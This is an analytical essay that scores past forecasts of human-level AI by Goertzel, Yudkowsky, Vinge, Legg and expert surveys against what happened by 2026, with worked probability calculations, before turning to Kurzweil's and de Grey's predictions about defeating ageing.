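The design is hard to test in pieces. In *CogPrime*, Goertzel (2012) claimed that a completed system would reach human-level intelligence after a modest amount of experience in a rich enough world, in an argument he described as qualitative. If intelligence appears only when all the parts work together, weak results from a half-built system are not evidence for or against the design. A funder therefore had to trust the argument or pay for the whole system to find out.

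### Yudkowsky's seed AI

In 2000, Yudkowsky planned to build a seed AI, a program that would start out less intelligent than a person and redesign itself repeatedly until it passed the human level. He thought the best existing example was Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that revised its own rules of thumb and had produced promising results in game-playing and chip design.

A program that redesigns itself takes off only if its gains don't shrink too quickly. Suppose the first redesign adds one unit of ability and each later one adds r times as much as the one before. If r is 0.5, the gains are 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ..., which never add up to more than 2, and the program stalls. If r is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. Yudkowsky's plan depended on r reaching 1 at some point, but he had no measurement of r. Eurisko was not encouraging, because its improvements tailed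 off and Lenat moved on to entering common-sense knowledge by hand.

Yudkowsky chose his target date by guessing when three technologies would arrive if progress continued at its current rate and no other breakthrough interfered. He guessed 2020 for AI, 2040 for copying a human mind into a computer, and about 2010 for nanotechnology, by which he meant machines that build objects molecule by molecule. He expected nanotechnology to lead to a war that might kill everyone, so he thought AI had to arrive at least ten years early. He also thought money and talent could speed up AI far more easily than mind-copying.

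The dates of 2020 and 2040 match Goertzel's dates for AI based on computer science and AI based on the brain, respectively. The match only weakly supports either man's forecast, because the two had been discussing these subjects on the same mailing lists.

Yudkowsky first gave a 95% chance that nanotechnology would arrive between 2002 and 2020, and then moved his midpoint from 2012 to 2010 or earlier. Nobody had built such machines by 2020, so under the logarithmic rule his 95% forecast scores ln 0.05, or about −3.0. A 50% forecast for the same interval would have scored −0.69. The 2010 target date was missed, and the danger that was supposed to make it the deadline had not appeared by then either.

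The plan's budget was small for its aim. Yudkowsky wrote that a true mind was too complex for any one project with realistic funding, so he wanted to start an AI industry whose programmers would share the work. He guessed that about $100,000 would be enough to start, with $300,000 available to continue for three years. That would pay for two programmers, Yudkowsky himself, who would start on the AI, and another who would write a new programming language called Flare. He admitted that two people were unlikely to bring about the singularity. In a note added after the institute's founding, he wrote that a private research team might build the seed AI with fewer resources than he had thought. He attributed the change to a better understanding of the problem, but neither estimate was based on a system that anyone had built.

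He also worried that even AI below the human level might raise productivity fast enough to cause mass unemployment. So for about the next ten years, he wanted to speed up uses such as education and hold back those that would replace the most workers.

### Yudkowsky's other dates, and why he dropped them

Yudkowsky gave several dates besides the target of 2010, and they meant different things. In a mailing-list post titled *The next 100 months*, Yudkowsky (1999) set out a "hoped-for timeline" in which the institute switched on a seed AI on 8 January 2008. It would begin rewriting itself at nine in the morning, and the singularity would arrive by two in the afternoon. By 2001 he wrote that he did not project a date. He would have liked 2005, and thought he had a reasonable chance of meeting it if someone gave him $100 million a year. The institute hoped to finish in about 2008.

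He also guessed when a singularity, by which he meant the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence, would actually happen. He recalled that a few years earlier he would have said 2005 to 2020, a range he got by widening his real guess of about 2008 to 2015 until an earlier or later date no longer seemed very likely. No singularity had happened by the end of 2020, so this guess was wrong, and unlike the target, it did not depend on funding.

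He had disowned it long before then. He later asked readers to treat everything he had written in or before 2001 as the work of a different person with the same name, whose opinions he did not share. His goals had changed as well as his forecasts. Goertzel told Shapira that in the early days Yudkowsky worried less about the dangers of AI because he believed that he alone knew how to build a safe one. Once he lost that belief, he no longer had a reason to want AI as soon as possible, because an AI built before the safety problem was solved would be the disaster he had hoped to prevent.

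By 2006 Yudkowsky had become sceptical of futurists who put dates on their predictions, and he has mostly avoided giving dates since. In a 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, he argued that even leading experts often fail to see a breakthrough coming shortly before it happens. That year he also bet the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would destroy the world before 2030, but he warned that the bet did not express a firm view. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone, but they say its timing is hard to predict and give no date.

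### How Goertzel's date moved

Goertzel went on giving dates, which makes his record much easier to follow.

| When he said it | Date for general AI | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2016, for a positive singularity | 10 |
| Printed early 2007 | 2020, without copying the brain | 13 |
| 2009 | 2016, repeating the talk of 2006 | 7 |
| About 2011 | 2019 to 2021, in the OpenCog roadmap | 8 to 10 |
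| August 2018 | Before August 2028 | Under 10 |
| 2023 | 2028 | 5 |
| Early 2024 | Most likely 2029 or 2030, possibly 2027 | 5 or 6 |
| January 2026 | 2027 or 2028 | 1 or 2 |
| Later in 2026 | 2029, with a range of 2027 to 2032 | 3 |

OpenCog, the open-source project that took over Novamente's software in 2008, produced the roadmap and warned in it that the timing was uncertain because the project's various funders had their own goals. In 2010 Goertzel was arguing with the Singularity Institute about safety. He thought that if a beneficial AI were held back over speculative fears, people it could have saved would die. Goertzel (2014) collected his essays of 2008 to 2011, with new introductions, in *Ten Years to the Singularity If We Really Really Try*. Ten years from the book's publication would be 2024, but the essays were old, so the title is not clearly a new forecast.

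In 2018 Goertzel no longer mentioned funding. *This is when experts think we'll develop AI as smart as humans* (Robitzski, 2018) quoted him as saying that the core algorithms already existed, that researchers needed only to connect them differently, and that human-level AI was less than ten years away. Asked for an exact day, he joked that he would delay it until his 60th birthday party on 8 December 2026.

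Goertzel's recent dates may turn out better than his views on method did. According to Mind Matters' *Are We on the Cusp of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)?* (2020), he expected deep neural networks, the layered kind behind most recent AI, to reach their limits "fairly soon" and thought this would start the revolution in general AI. ChatGPT, which appeared in late 2022, is built on a deep neural network, and Goertzel now says it persuaded companies and governments to take general AI seriously.

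The Stiles-Nicholson Brain Institute lists a 2023 talk by Goertzel titled "AGI is 5 Years Away!" In early 2024 he told a conference in Panama that AGI would most likely arrive in 2029 or 2030 but could come in 2027, as reported by Al-Sibai in *Artificial Superintelligence Could Arrive by 2027, Scientist Predicts*. He had given Koetsier a similar forecast shortly before the conference, in *AGI in 3 to 8 years*. He reasoned, as Kurzweil had, that a single computer would match the processing power of a brain by about 2029 or 2030, according to Felton (2024) in *Top Computer Scientist Thinks Super-Intelligent AI Could Be Here By 2029*.

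In *Nine Predictions for AI in 2026, from the Father of AGI*, Goertzel (2026) called general AI in 2026 possible but not probable, and gave 2027 or 2028 as his best guess. In the later interview with Shapira, he agreed that 2029 was still a good estimate. In an undated podcast by Wilser, he gave one to three years. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty he admits to.

Between 2006 and 2018, his predicted date for general AI moved about twelve years later, so it stayed roughly a decade away. The date has hardly changed since, so the remaining wait has shortened as time has passed. All the forecasts he made from 2018 onwards are still open.

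Goertzel also told Shapira that he had agreed with Kurzweil about 2029 from the start. His talk printed in 2007 doesn't show this. In it, he gave his own dates, 2020 and 2040, and introduced them as a "potshot" at some of Kurzweil's. He may have believed in 2029 if the world carried on as usual and in an earlier date if it made a serious effort. In the interview, he argued that Kurzweil's curves already accounted for how slowly people invest.

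### What the projects built

In 2007 Goertzel described Novamente as perhaps 40% implemented. It had been a spare-time project since 2001 and had only recently gained three full-time staff. Some components were already in commercial use for biology and language processing, and customers included the US National Institutes of Health and an army intelligence command. Goertzel said these customers needed fairly simple pattern-finding, and none had wanted to fund a system able to understand itself. Novamente also controlled a character in a simulated world built on a video-game engine. The character walked awkwardly, played fetch, and took tests of whether it remembered that a hidden object still existed, but it had done little language learning.

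Two years later Goertzel showed the Singularity Summit a Second Life demonstration about ambiguous sentences. The reporter for The New Atlantis, who had some machine learning experience, thought the problem strangely basic for such a grand title. In an early 2009 copy of the OpenCog wiki, the first phase of a plan aimed to produce a character that could hold a simple English conversation about its surroundings, for example by naming the objects on a table.

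If part-time work from 2001 to 2006 completed 40% of the system, the same pace would have completed the other 60% in eight or nine years, by about 2015, without new funding. In 2014 Goertzel and Yu wrote in *From here to AGI* that complex designs aimed at general AI "remain partially implemented and inadequately tested". They were describing the whole field, which included Goertzel's own system. Either the 40% figure had left out much of the difficult work or the design had grown. Both problems are common in software, and either is a reason to doubt the five-year estimate even if the project had been funded.

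A new version, Hyperon, later replaced OpenCog. In 2026 Goertzel said that his team had spent three years building a foundation that could run at large scale, that it now basically worked, and that they were rebuilding two decades of prototypes on it. The most promising product was OmegaClaw, an assistant that combines a large language model, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, with OpenCog's store of nodes and links. The store serves as a long-term memory of OmegaClaw's users, its past actions and the changes it has made to its own code. Goertzel called OmegaClaw the first practical system of his career that could do more than he thought he had put in, although it depended on standard language models for much of its ability. It was still a prototype, and he acknowledged that its advantages did not necessarily show up on benchmarks.

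That is some evidence for his idea that different components can help one another, but it does not show that the original design would have worked, since the language model did not exist in 2007. Goertzel still thinks language models cannot become general AI by themselves, because developers train and then freeze them, while a brain keeps learning as it works.

Yudkowsky's plan produced much less software. The Singularity Institute started work on the Flare language in 2001 but soon dropped it, and never built a seed AI. It turned to research on making powerful AI safe, and for a time also sponsored some of Goertzel's work.

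### When the condition fails

A forecast of the form "general AI within ten years if we really try" is conditional on a serious effort and doesn't include the probability of that effort. Suppose, for illustration, that Goertzel had given a 50% chance of success with a serious effort, a 1% chance without one, and a 5% chance that the effort would happen. The overall chance of general AI by 2016 would then have been 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95, or about 3.5%. He could therefore have believed his title and still expected no general AI by 2016.

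The condition was not met by any ordinary standard, so the passing of 2016 does not count against Goertzel. The Manhattan Project employed well over 100,000 people at its peak, while Novamente had three full-time staff. In 2009 Goertzel was still asking the summit audience for money and programmers. When Shapira suggested to him in 2026 that the forecast had been a decade early, he replied that humanity had not really tried, which is a fair answer given the evidence from his own project and the field around it.

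In 2006, a government could have afforded enough hardware to match Kurzweil's figure for a brain. It would have taken about 29,000 of the GeForce cards sold late that year, at a cost of about $17 million, and wiring them together and powering them would have cost much more. But nobody knew what software to run on them, so these prices do not settle whether computers were too slow for a project to succeed with any amount of money.

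Goertzel said in 2026 that people invest heavily in something only after it has proved itself in practice. If so, general AI lacked funding in 2006 partly because no approach had yet shown much, and a crash programme might have spent billions on designs that failed. This makes the condition "if we really try" hard to interpret, because it leaves open which approach would have been tried. If the effort had gone to Novamente, success would have depended on Novamente's design, and there was little evidence that it would work.

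The project got more money later, when SingularityNET, which Goertzel founded in 2017, raised about $36 million that year by selling digital tokens. Shapira put the market value of the token's successor at $541 million in 2026, though that is the total price of the tokens, not a research budget. The 2007 estimate was that Novamente would need five years with enough funding, but general AI had not arrived by late 2022, five years after the token sale. This is only a weak test, because Goertzel never said how much funding would be enough, and he says that SingularityNET mainly built a decentralised network for running AI. Yudkowsky gave a clearer figure, $100 million a year, but his institute never came near it.

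Goertzel also made a related, unconditional forecast that did well. Goertzel (2007) expected research on general AI to revive within 5 to 15 years, between about 2012 and 2022, and said that one exciting announcement of a moderate breakthrough would make the field explode. He estimated at the time that perhaps 50 out of 2,000 people at an AI conference wanted to discuss the subject. OpenAI was founded in 2015 with general AI as its stated goal, and the field exploded with ChatGPT at the very end of his window, although the breakthrough came from neural networks and not from designs like his.

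The condition on the ten-year forecast may also have been met. Goertzel says that the species is really trying today and that the change came with ChatGPT. If the ten years start in late 2022, they end in late 2032, the far end of the range he gave Shapira. General AI by then would support his claim about what a serious effort could achieve, but it would support his claim about the design only if something like Hyperon reached it first.

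## Forecasts stated as ranges and probabilities: Vinge, Legg and the polls

Vinge and Legg did not tie their dates to any particular project. Legg described his forecast in enough detail for us to calculate how likely he thought general AI was to arrive by now. From 2006 onwards, other people polled groups of researchers and enthusiasts, and similar surveys have continued to 2026.

### Vinge's range

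In his 1993 essay "The Coming Technological Singularity", Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He also predicted that people would have the technological means to create it within thirty years, by 2023. That second forecast is hard to judge, because computers might be powerful enough to run a superhuman mind years before anyone knew how to program one.

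By 2010 friends were asking Vinge whether the singularity was on schedule. He kept his range and argued that the event was likely because there were several ways to reach it. Besides AI, he listed close links between people and computers, the combination of humanity with its computer networks, and "Digital Gaia", a world full of tiny networked sensors and processors. He estimated that hundreds of thousands of researchers were working on some part of this, many without knowing it.

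Having more routes raises the odds of success, but by less if the routes tend to fail together. If each of Vinge's four routes had an independent 30% chance of success by 2030, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, but it would stay near 30% if they all depended on the same software breakthrough. Vinge's routes all need cheap computing and better programs, so his list supports the forecast less than four independent routes would.

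The variety also makes it harder to say whether the event has happened. Vinge's definition requires creatures that are better than humans at every kind of thinking, which excludes a billion people with search engines, though someone might call them superhuman because they can answer questions that no individual could. By that definition the singularity had not happened by late 2026, and his range runs to the end of 2030. He was right that it would not come before 2005, but few people in 1993 would have disagreed.

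### How Legg arrived at 2025

Since 1999, Legg had been predicting roughly human-level AI for 2025. He explained his reasons in a blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009), at the end of 2009, when he was studying neuroscience at University College London. He plotted the speed of the fastest supercomputers over 50 years and expected about 10¹⁸ operations a second by 2020 and 10²⁰ before 2030. The fastest machine of 2020, Japan's Fugaku, reached about 4.4 × 10¹⁷, and the American machine Frontier passed 10¹⁸ in 2022, so the first forecast was about two years early. The second could still come true, but the fastest supercomputer of late 2025 was about 55 times too slow.

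Legg concluded that computing power was no longer the obstacle and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. He looked to the brain for hints. It seems to learn partly by predicting a reward, comparing the prediction with the actual reward, and adjusting to reduce the error. Computer scientists already had a method that worked this way, temporal difference learning, and Legg took the match as a sign that the method could form part of a general AI.

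Legg called the cortex, the brain's outer layer, the "really tough nut to crack". He doubted that neuroscientists would explain it soon enough to help, but he guessed that within ten years machine-learning models would become powerful enough to do its job. The first candidates he named were deep belief networks, an early kind of deep neural network. Later progress came from other kinds of deep network, but his guess was closer to what happened than Kurzweil's plan to copy the brain or Goertzel's to design a mind by hand.

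Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented on the post, objected to Legg's 90% confidence in the years 2018 to 2036. He argued that most people with comparable knowledge seemed to disagree, so Legg needed a good explanation of why they were wrong. He gave the MIT cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum as an example of an expert who disagreed very strongly. Legg replied that very few people followed neuroscience, AI design and the growth of computing all at once, and that those he had asked gave roughly similar dates, though he admitted that they were probably not a representative group. Shulman's objection concerns the width of the range more than its centre, since Legg could be right about the late 2020s and still have had too little evidence to leave only 10% for all the years outside an 18-year window.

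### Working through the distribution

On 31 December 2011 Legg left his forecast unchanged and described it as a log-normal distribution with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028, provided that nothing like a nuclear war intervened. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. The probability therefore rises quickly to a peak at the mode, the most likely year, and then falls slowly through a long tail of late dates. The median, the date with equal chances on either side, comes after the mode, and the long tail pulls the mean, or average, later still.

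Those two figures are enough to reconstruct the whole curve if we count from 2011. The mode is then 14 years and the mean 17. Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm of the waiting time. For any log-normal distribution:

mode = e^(μ − σ²)  and  mean = e^(μ + σ²/2)

Dividing the mean by the mode gives 17/14 = e^(1.5σ²), so σ² is about 0.129 and σ about 0.36. μ is then about 2.77, and the median, e^μ, is 15.9 years, which falls in 2027.

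| By the end of | Chance of human-level AI in the reconstruction |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 6% |
| 2023 | 22% |
| 2026 | 43% |
| 2028 | 57% |
| 2030 | 69% |
| 2036 | 89% |
| 2040 | 95% |

These percentages are a reconstruction, since Legg published the curve's shape, mode and mean but not its starting year. The choice of year makes little difference, as counting from 1999 or 2009 instead gives 44% or 45% for the end of 2026. The shortest interval that contains 90% of the reconstructed curve runs from about 2018 to 2037, close to the interval Legg gave in 2009.

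Legg's forecast, as reconstructed, gives a 57% chance that 2026 will end without human-level AI, so that outcome would not discredit it. The forecast also leaves a 31% chance for the years after 2030, when the arrival of human-level AI would have surprised Vinge.

### From a mean of 2028 to "50% by 2028"

Later accounts usually describe the forecast as a 50% chance by 2028. In October 2023 the Chinese technology site ITHome reported, in *谷歌 DeepMind 联合创始人*, that Legg still held this view, and traced it to his blog at the end of 2011. But the blog post gave 2028 as the mean, and its curve gives a 57% chance of arrival by the end of that year. Legg contributed to the confusion in a written interview in 2011, where he gave a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. Those figures have a much longer tail than the blog post's log-normal curve, which reaches 90% in about 2036.

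By then Legg had cofounded the AI company DeepMind, which Google later bought, and he is now its chief AGI scientist. In March 2024, according to ITPro Today's *DeepMind Co-founder* (2024), he still gave even odds of AGI by 2028. By AGI he meant a system that at least matches the range of people's mental abilities. He also said practical use was decades away, because costs had to fall and robotics had to mature. His forecast therefore does not imply that machines will replace most workers soon after AGI exists.

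In December 2025 Legg gave the same 50 percent odds for "minimal AGI" by 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expected full AGI, which would cover exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years later. To test whether an AI had reached the minimal level, he proposed giving it a large set of typical human tasks, then having teams of people with full access to the system spend months looking for anything it could not do.

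Legg repeated "50% by 2028" year after year, but someone who keeps the same probability curve has to lower the odds for a fixed deadline as the years pass without the event. On the reconstructed curve, the chance of arrival by the end of 2028, given no arrival yet, was about 45% at the end of 2023 and 33% at the end of 2025. At the end of 2026 it will be (0.57 − 0.43)/(1 − 0.43), or about 24%. By staying at 50%, Legg either became more optimistic or lowered the standard. He may have done some of both, because "roughly human level" in 2011 was vague enough to mean either minimal or full AGI.

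CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports* said that in mid-September 2026 Legg was still "comfortable" with a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, and thought it premature to say that anyone had achieved AGI. On 25 November he brought his timeline forward, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), and Inc. Russia reported that he had raised the odds of AGI by 2028 to 65%. This latest change followed a series of AI-assisted results in mathematics and physics, some of them still unverified.

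Legg also predicted in his 2009 post that when human-level AI came, sceptics would deny it. He may well be right, but this prediction gives him a reason to discount anyone who says he was wrong. The test he proposed in 2025 is fairer because outsiders could run it.

### The "proto-AGI" due by 2019

In his post at the end of 2011, Legg also expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years. It would have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, all learned rather than programmed, and it would solve a range of simple problems, including new ones.

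By the end of 2019 researchers had separate learned systems for each ability. Neural networks recognised images and speech, OpenAI's GPT-2 wrote passable paragraphs, and an OpenAI robot hand had learned to turn a Rubik's cube. No well-known system combined these abilities. DeepMind's Gato came much closer in May 2022. It was a single network that could caption pictures, hold a simple conversation, play video games and stack blocks with a robot arm, but it did not process sound and was not very good at tasks unlike those it was trained on.

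Taken literally, Legg's forecast failed, because he described a single system and the deadline passed without it. The forecast was still useful because he named the abilities, said that machines would learn them, and was about two and a half years too early for most of them. A determined effort might have produced such a system by 2019, but Legg had not made his forecast conditional on such an effort.

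### The polls around the movement

In a 2006 poll at the conference for AI's fiftieth anniversary, 41% of the 123 people who answered expected a full simulation of human intelligence to take more than 50 years, and another 41% said it would never happen (Müller and Bostrom 2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*). Only nine people expected it within 25 years.

In August 2007 the futurist Bruce Klein asked online, "When will AI surpass human-level intelligence?" He got 888 replies, and about half gave a date before 2050. AI Impacts' *Klein AGI Survey* describes the respondents only as "friends", without saying what kind. Klein worked with Goertzel's company Novamente and with the Singularity Institute, so it is likely that many respondents came from the singularitarian movement, whose forecasts their answers seemed to confirm.

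Goertzel helped to run the next poll himself, at a conference on general AI in Washington in March 2009. Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010), in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, questioned 21 participants, 17 of them active in AI research. They asked about several milestones separately, and the median answers were:

| Milestone | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do as well as a child in the third grade, aged about nine | 2020 | 2030 | 2075 |
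| Pass the Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Do research worthy of a Nobel prize | 2020 | 2045 | 2100 |

People often quote the middle row as the date for human-level AI, but AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* points out that participants may not have agreed on what a Turing test was. The organisers encouraged those who asked to think of a one-hour conversation, because a chatbot might get through five minutes with tricks. Participants also disagreed about the order of the milestones. One thought Nobel-level research easier than the Turing test, since a machine doing research would not have to hide its superiority. Another warned that advances in language processing might let a program pass a third-grade exam without being as intelligent as a third-grader. That was a good warning, because language models later passed much harder exams while still making mistakes that a child would not.

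One participant predicted that in thirty years, or by about 2039, computers could do virtually all the intellectual work of trained people such as doctors, lawyers and programmers for pennies an hour. He expected this to eliminate almost all decently paid jobs. Few forecasts from the period cover work in as much detail, and it is too early to judge this one.

The answers about funding count against Goertzel's view that the world only needed to try. When the organisers asked participants to imagine $100 billion a year for general AI, their dates moved by only a few years. A typing error put $1 billion on some forms, which makes this result less reliable. The participants' reasons are more informative. They thought the field needed new ideas from a few capable people, money would attract administrators, and better tools would take time regardless of spending. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011),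 in *How long until human-level AI?*, add that the experts were especially sceptical of concentrating the money on a few approaches, which is how a crash programme for Novamente would have worked. These experts stood to gain from more funding, so their doubts were probably sincere. They may still have been wrong, since the later breakthroughs needed enormous sums for computing.

In January 2011 the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute polled people at a conference on machine intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, asked when a machine could substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. The median answers from 35 people were 2028 for a 10% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2150 for 90%. The middle half of the answers for the 50% date ranged from 2040 to 2080,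 and two people implied it would never happen.

The Oxford form also included a question on whether IBM's computer Watson would beat two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* a month later. The median respondent gave it a 64.5% chance, and it won. We can learn very little from one correct forecast at those odds, but the answer shows that people who expected human-level AI this century could be cautious about a near-term event.

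Müller and Bostrom ran a larger survey in 2012 and 2013, asking when machines could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Of the 549 people they approached, 170 replied. The median years were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. When asked which kinds of research would contribute most, 48% chose cognitive science, 40% artificial neural networks and 36% large datasets. The last two later became the basis of the leading AI systems.

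### Who answered

The overall dates combine groups with different expectations. Participants in two conferences on general AI gave 2040 as the median date for a 50% chance, while the hundred most-cited AI authors gave 2050. Among the conference participants, 46% thought that emulating a whole brain would contribute greatly to developing general AI, while none of the most-cited authors did. Enthusiasm for general AI seems to have brought the median date forward by about a decade, if the people who replied resemble those who did not.

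The people who replied may not represent everyone who was asked. About 65% of the conference participants replied, against 29% of the most-cited authors and 10% of the members of a Greek AI association. Someone who thinks the question silly has little reason to fill in the form. In the Oxford poll, 35 of about 85 people replied, and roughly half of those 35 put the even-odds date at 2050 or earlier. That is about 17 people, so we can safely say only that at least a fifth of those present held that view.

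AI Impacts warns that several of these groups probably over-represent especially optimistic people. The polls largely agree, mostly giving a 10% chance in the 2020s and a 50% chance between 2040 and 2050. In *A summary of AI surveys*, Grace (2015) thought this was mostly evidence that people talk to each other and hear the same famous predictions. She still counted it as some evidence of accuracy, because wildly different results would have proved that most of the surveys were wrong. That seems right, though agreement among people who attend the same conferences only weakly supports their dates.

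### How the dates moved up to 2026

Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, and her colleagues reduced the selection problem by writing to everyone who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. They asked when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by about 2060 in the 2022 survey, and by 2047 in the 2023 survey, which 2,778 people answered. The 13-year shift between the last two surveys came after the release of ChatGPT.

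Response rates were still low, at 21% in 2016 and 17% in 2022, and only 45 of about 740 respondents in 2022 had taken part before, according to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*. The results therefore show changes in the field more than individuals changing their minds. The researchers were also slow to notice some progress. In 2023 they expected AI to manage simple Python programming in 2025, though it could probably do so already, according to a contributor to the online discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030*.

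Forecasts on Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' predictions, moved further. In early 2022, its median dates for two questions about general AI were both later than 2040. By July 2026, according to its list of AGI questions, the median was August 2028 for the easier question and October 2032 for the harder one, each with more than about 1,800 forecasters.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, got later dates from its panel of experts in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reported that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, with a median date of 2050 if they did. Together, these figures imply only about a 40% chance by 2050. The institute's superforecasters, people with unusually good records on earlier questions, gave a median date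 of 2047 on the same condition. They too had moved their forecasts earlier. In the institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave only about a 20% chance that general AI would exist by 2050, although the question then was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say that it did.

Some forecasts changed direction. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI took over all programming work at a leading company in early 2027. The group had chosen 2027 as the most likely year, though its members' median estimates were later. Legg's dates of 2025 and 2027 differed in the same way. At the end of 2025 the group moved its dates for automated programming about three years later. In April 2026 Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead moved them earlier again in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, estimating that the length of task AI could complete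 was doubling about every four months.

### Why the dates are not comparable

An average of these dates would mean as little as Kelly's average of 2007, because each group was forecasting something different.

| Asked in | Event | Date for a 50% chance | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Passes the Turing test | 2040 | 31 |
| 2011 | Substitutes for people in virtually all cognitive tasks | 2050 | 39 |
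| 2012–13 | Does most professions as well as a typical person | 2040 | 27 |
| 2016 | Does every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2061 | 45 |
| 2023 | The same | 2047 | 24 |
| 2026 | Metaculus, easier question | 2028 | 2 |
| 2026 | Metaculus, harder question | 2032 | 6 |
| 2026 | Beats nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical job | 2050, if before 2100 | 24 |

The easier Metaculus question requires a single system to pass a Turing test, do well on two written tests and learn an old video game. The harder one also requires it to assemble a complicated model car by controlling a robot. The institute's panel had to imagine an AI that outperforms strong professionals in every desk job, with no weak spots. If an AI met the first of these standards in 2028 and the last in 2050, both forecasts would be right.

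Even small changes in a question's wording can shift forecasts more than years of progress in AI do. Grace's team asked respondents about tasks, and also asked some of them when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The two dates should be close, since a machine that can do every task can do every job made up of those tasks. In 2023, however, the 50% date for occupations was 2116, 69 years after the date for tasks. Between 2016 and 2022, the date for tasks moved about a year earlier, while the date for occupations moved more than two decades later, to 2164.

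## Kurzweil and de Grey on when medicine would outpace ageing

Kurzweil and de Grey both thought that medicine could reach longevity escape velocity within a few decades. Kurzweil assumed that biology would follow the same exponential growth he had used to predict when general AI would arrive. De Grey instead listed the repairs an ageing body needs and estimated how long scientists would take to develop them. His forecast, like Goertzel's, depended on a particular plan and on funding for it.

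### Kurzweil's three bridges

Kurzweil described a three-stage route to radical life extension in a February 2006 interview with Brown (2006), *Reprogramming your Biochemistry for Immortality*. He called the stages bridges because each would keep people alive until the next was ready.

Bridge One was what people could already do with diet, medical tests and supplements. Kurzweil took 250 supplements a day. Bridge Two, biotechnology, would bring drugs and cell therapies that reprogram the body's chemistry. He expected these in ten or fifteen years, between 2016 and 2021. Bridge Three, nanotechnology, would follow in about 20 years, around 2026, when robots the size of blood cells would destroy germs, correct errors in DNA and clear blocked arteries. Later in the interview he allowed 25 years for the robots to become sophisticated, which moves the date to 2031.

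Kurzweil's evidence for Bridge One came partly from tests on himself. Tests of memory, reaction time and touch put his biological age at 38 when he was 40, and at 40 when he was 57. He admitted that people could dispute the tests. Even if they are sound, results from one man cannot separate the effect of the supplements from that of good genes. Kurzweil also ran a company that sold supplements.

In support of Bridge Two, Kurzweil argued that biology had become an information technology. He said researchers used to find drugs by trial and error, often without knowing why they worked, but could now read genes, work out what they did and switch them on or off. He described mice whose fat cells lacked a working copy of one gene. The mice ate greedily but stayed slim and lived 20% longer.

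Kurzweil based his expected pace of medical progress on the Human Genome Project. Halfway through its fifteen years, the project had sequenced only 1% of the genome, and sceptics called it a failure. But the amount sequenced was doubling every year, and seven doublings take 1% past 100%, so the project finished on time. Kurzweil wrote in *The near-term inevitability of radical life extension and expansion* (2006) that if the tools for treating disease and ageing also doubled in power every year, radical life extension was "only a couple of decades away".

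The price of sequencing had not fallen quite as fast as he claimed. He wrote elsewhere that it halved every year, but he told Brown that sequencing one letter of DNA cost ten dollars in 1990 and a penny in 2006, which is one halving every 19 months. The price later fell at close to the rate he claimed. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, sequencing a human genome cost about $9 million in mid-2007 and about $500 in 2022.

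The argument is weakest where it moves from reading genes to repairing bodies. The human genome has about three billion letters, so anyone could calculate how many doublings remained before the project was finished. No such calculation was possible for ageing, because nobody knew how many discoveries a treatment would need. Kurzweil's argument for general AI has the same gap, since he could measure hardware but not software.

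Torcetrapib, one of the drugs he praised, shows how wide the gap can be. It blocks an enzyme that destroys "good" cholesterol, and he noted that Pfizer was spending a record $1 billion on the final trials. Pfizer stopped them in December 2006, ten months after the interview, because more patients were dying with the drug than without it. Torcetrapib raised good cholesterol as intended but did not make patients healthier. Drug research as a whole was not getting cheaper either. Jack Scannell and colleagues calculated in 2012 that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950.

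### De Grey's seven repairs

De Grey worked in artificial intelligence before he turned to biology, and he described himself as an engineer first. In *Modest and dramatic human life extension* (2006), a paper for a 2005 conference, he considered three ways to postpone ageing. One was to attack a single cause, such as the reactive molecules called free radicals, but he saw no evidence that any one cause drove the rest. Another was to imitate the effects of a very low-calorie diet, which lengthens the lives of yeast, worms, flies and rodents. He pointed out that the gain was roughly six months to a year in every species tested, which is a lot for a mouse but not for a person.

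De Grey preferred to repair damage, by which he meant lasting side effects of the body's normal chemistry that become harmful once enough of them accumulate. This damage builds up throughout life, yet most people function well until middle age, so the body must tolerate some of it. Doctors would therefore need only to keep the damage below the harmful level. They would not have to stop it from forming or fully understand the chemistry that produces it.

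De Grey sorted the damage into seven kinds and proposed a repair for each:

| Damage | Proposed repair |
|---|---|
| Cells die or shrink and the body does not replace them | Stem cells, growth factors and exercise |
| Harmful cells build up, including "senescent" cells that have stopped dividing | Kill them |
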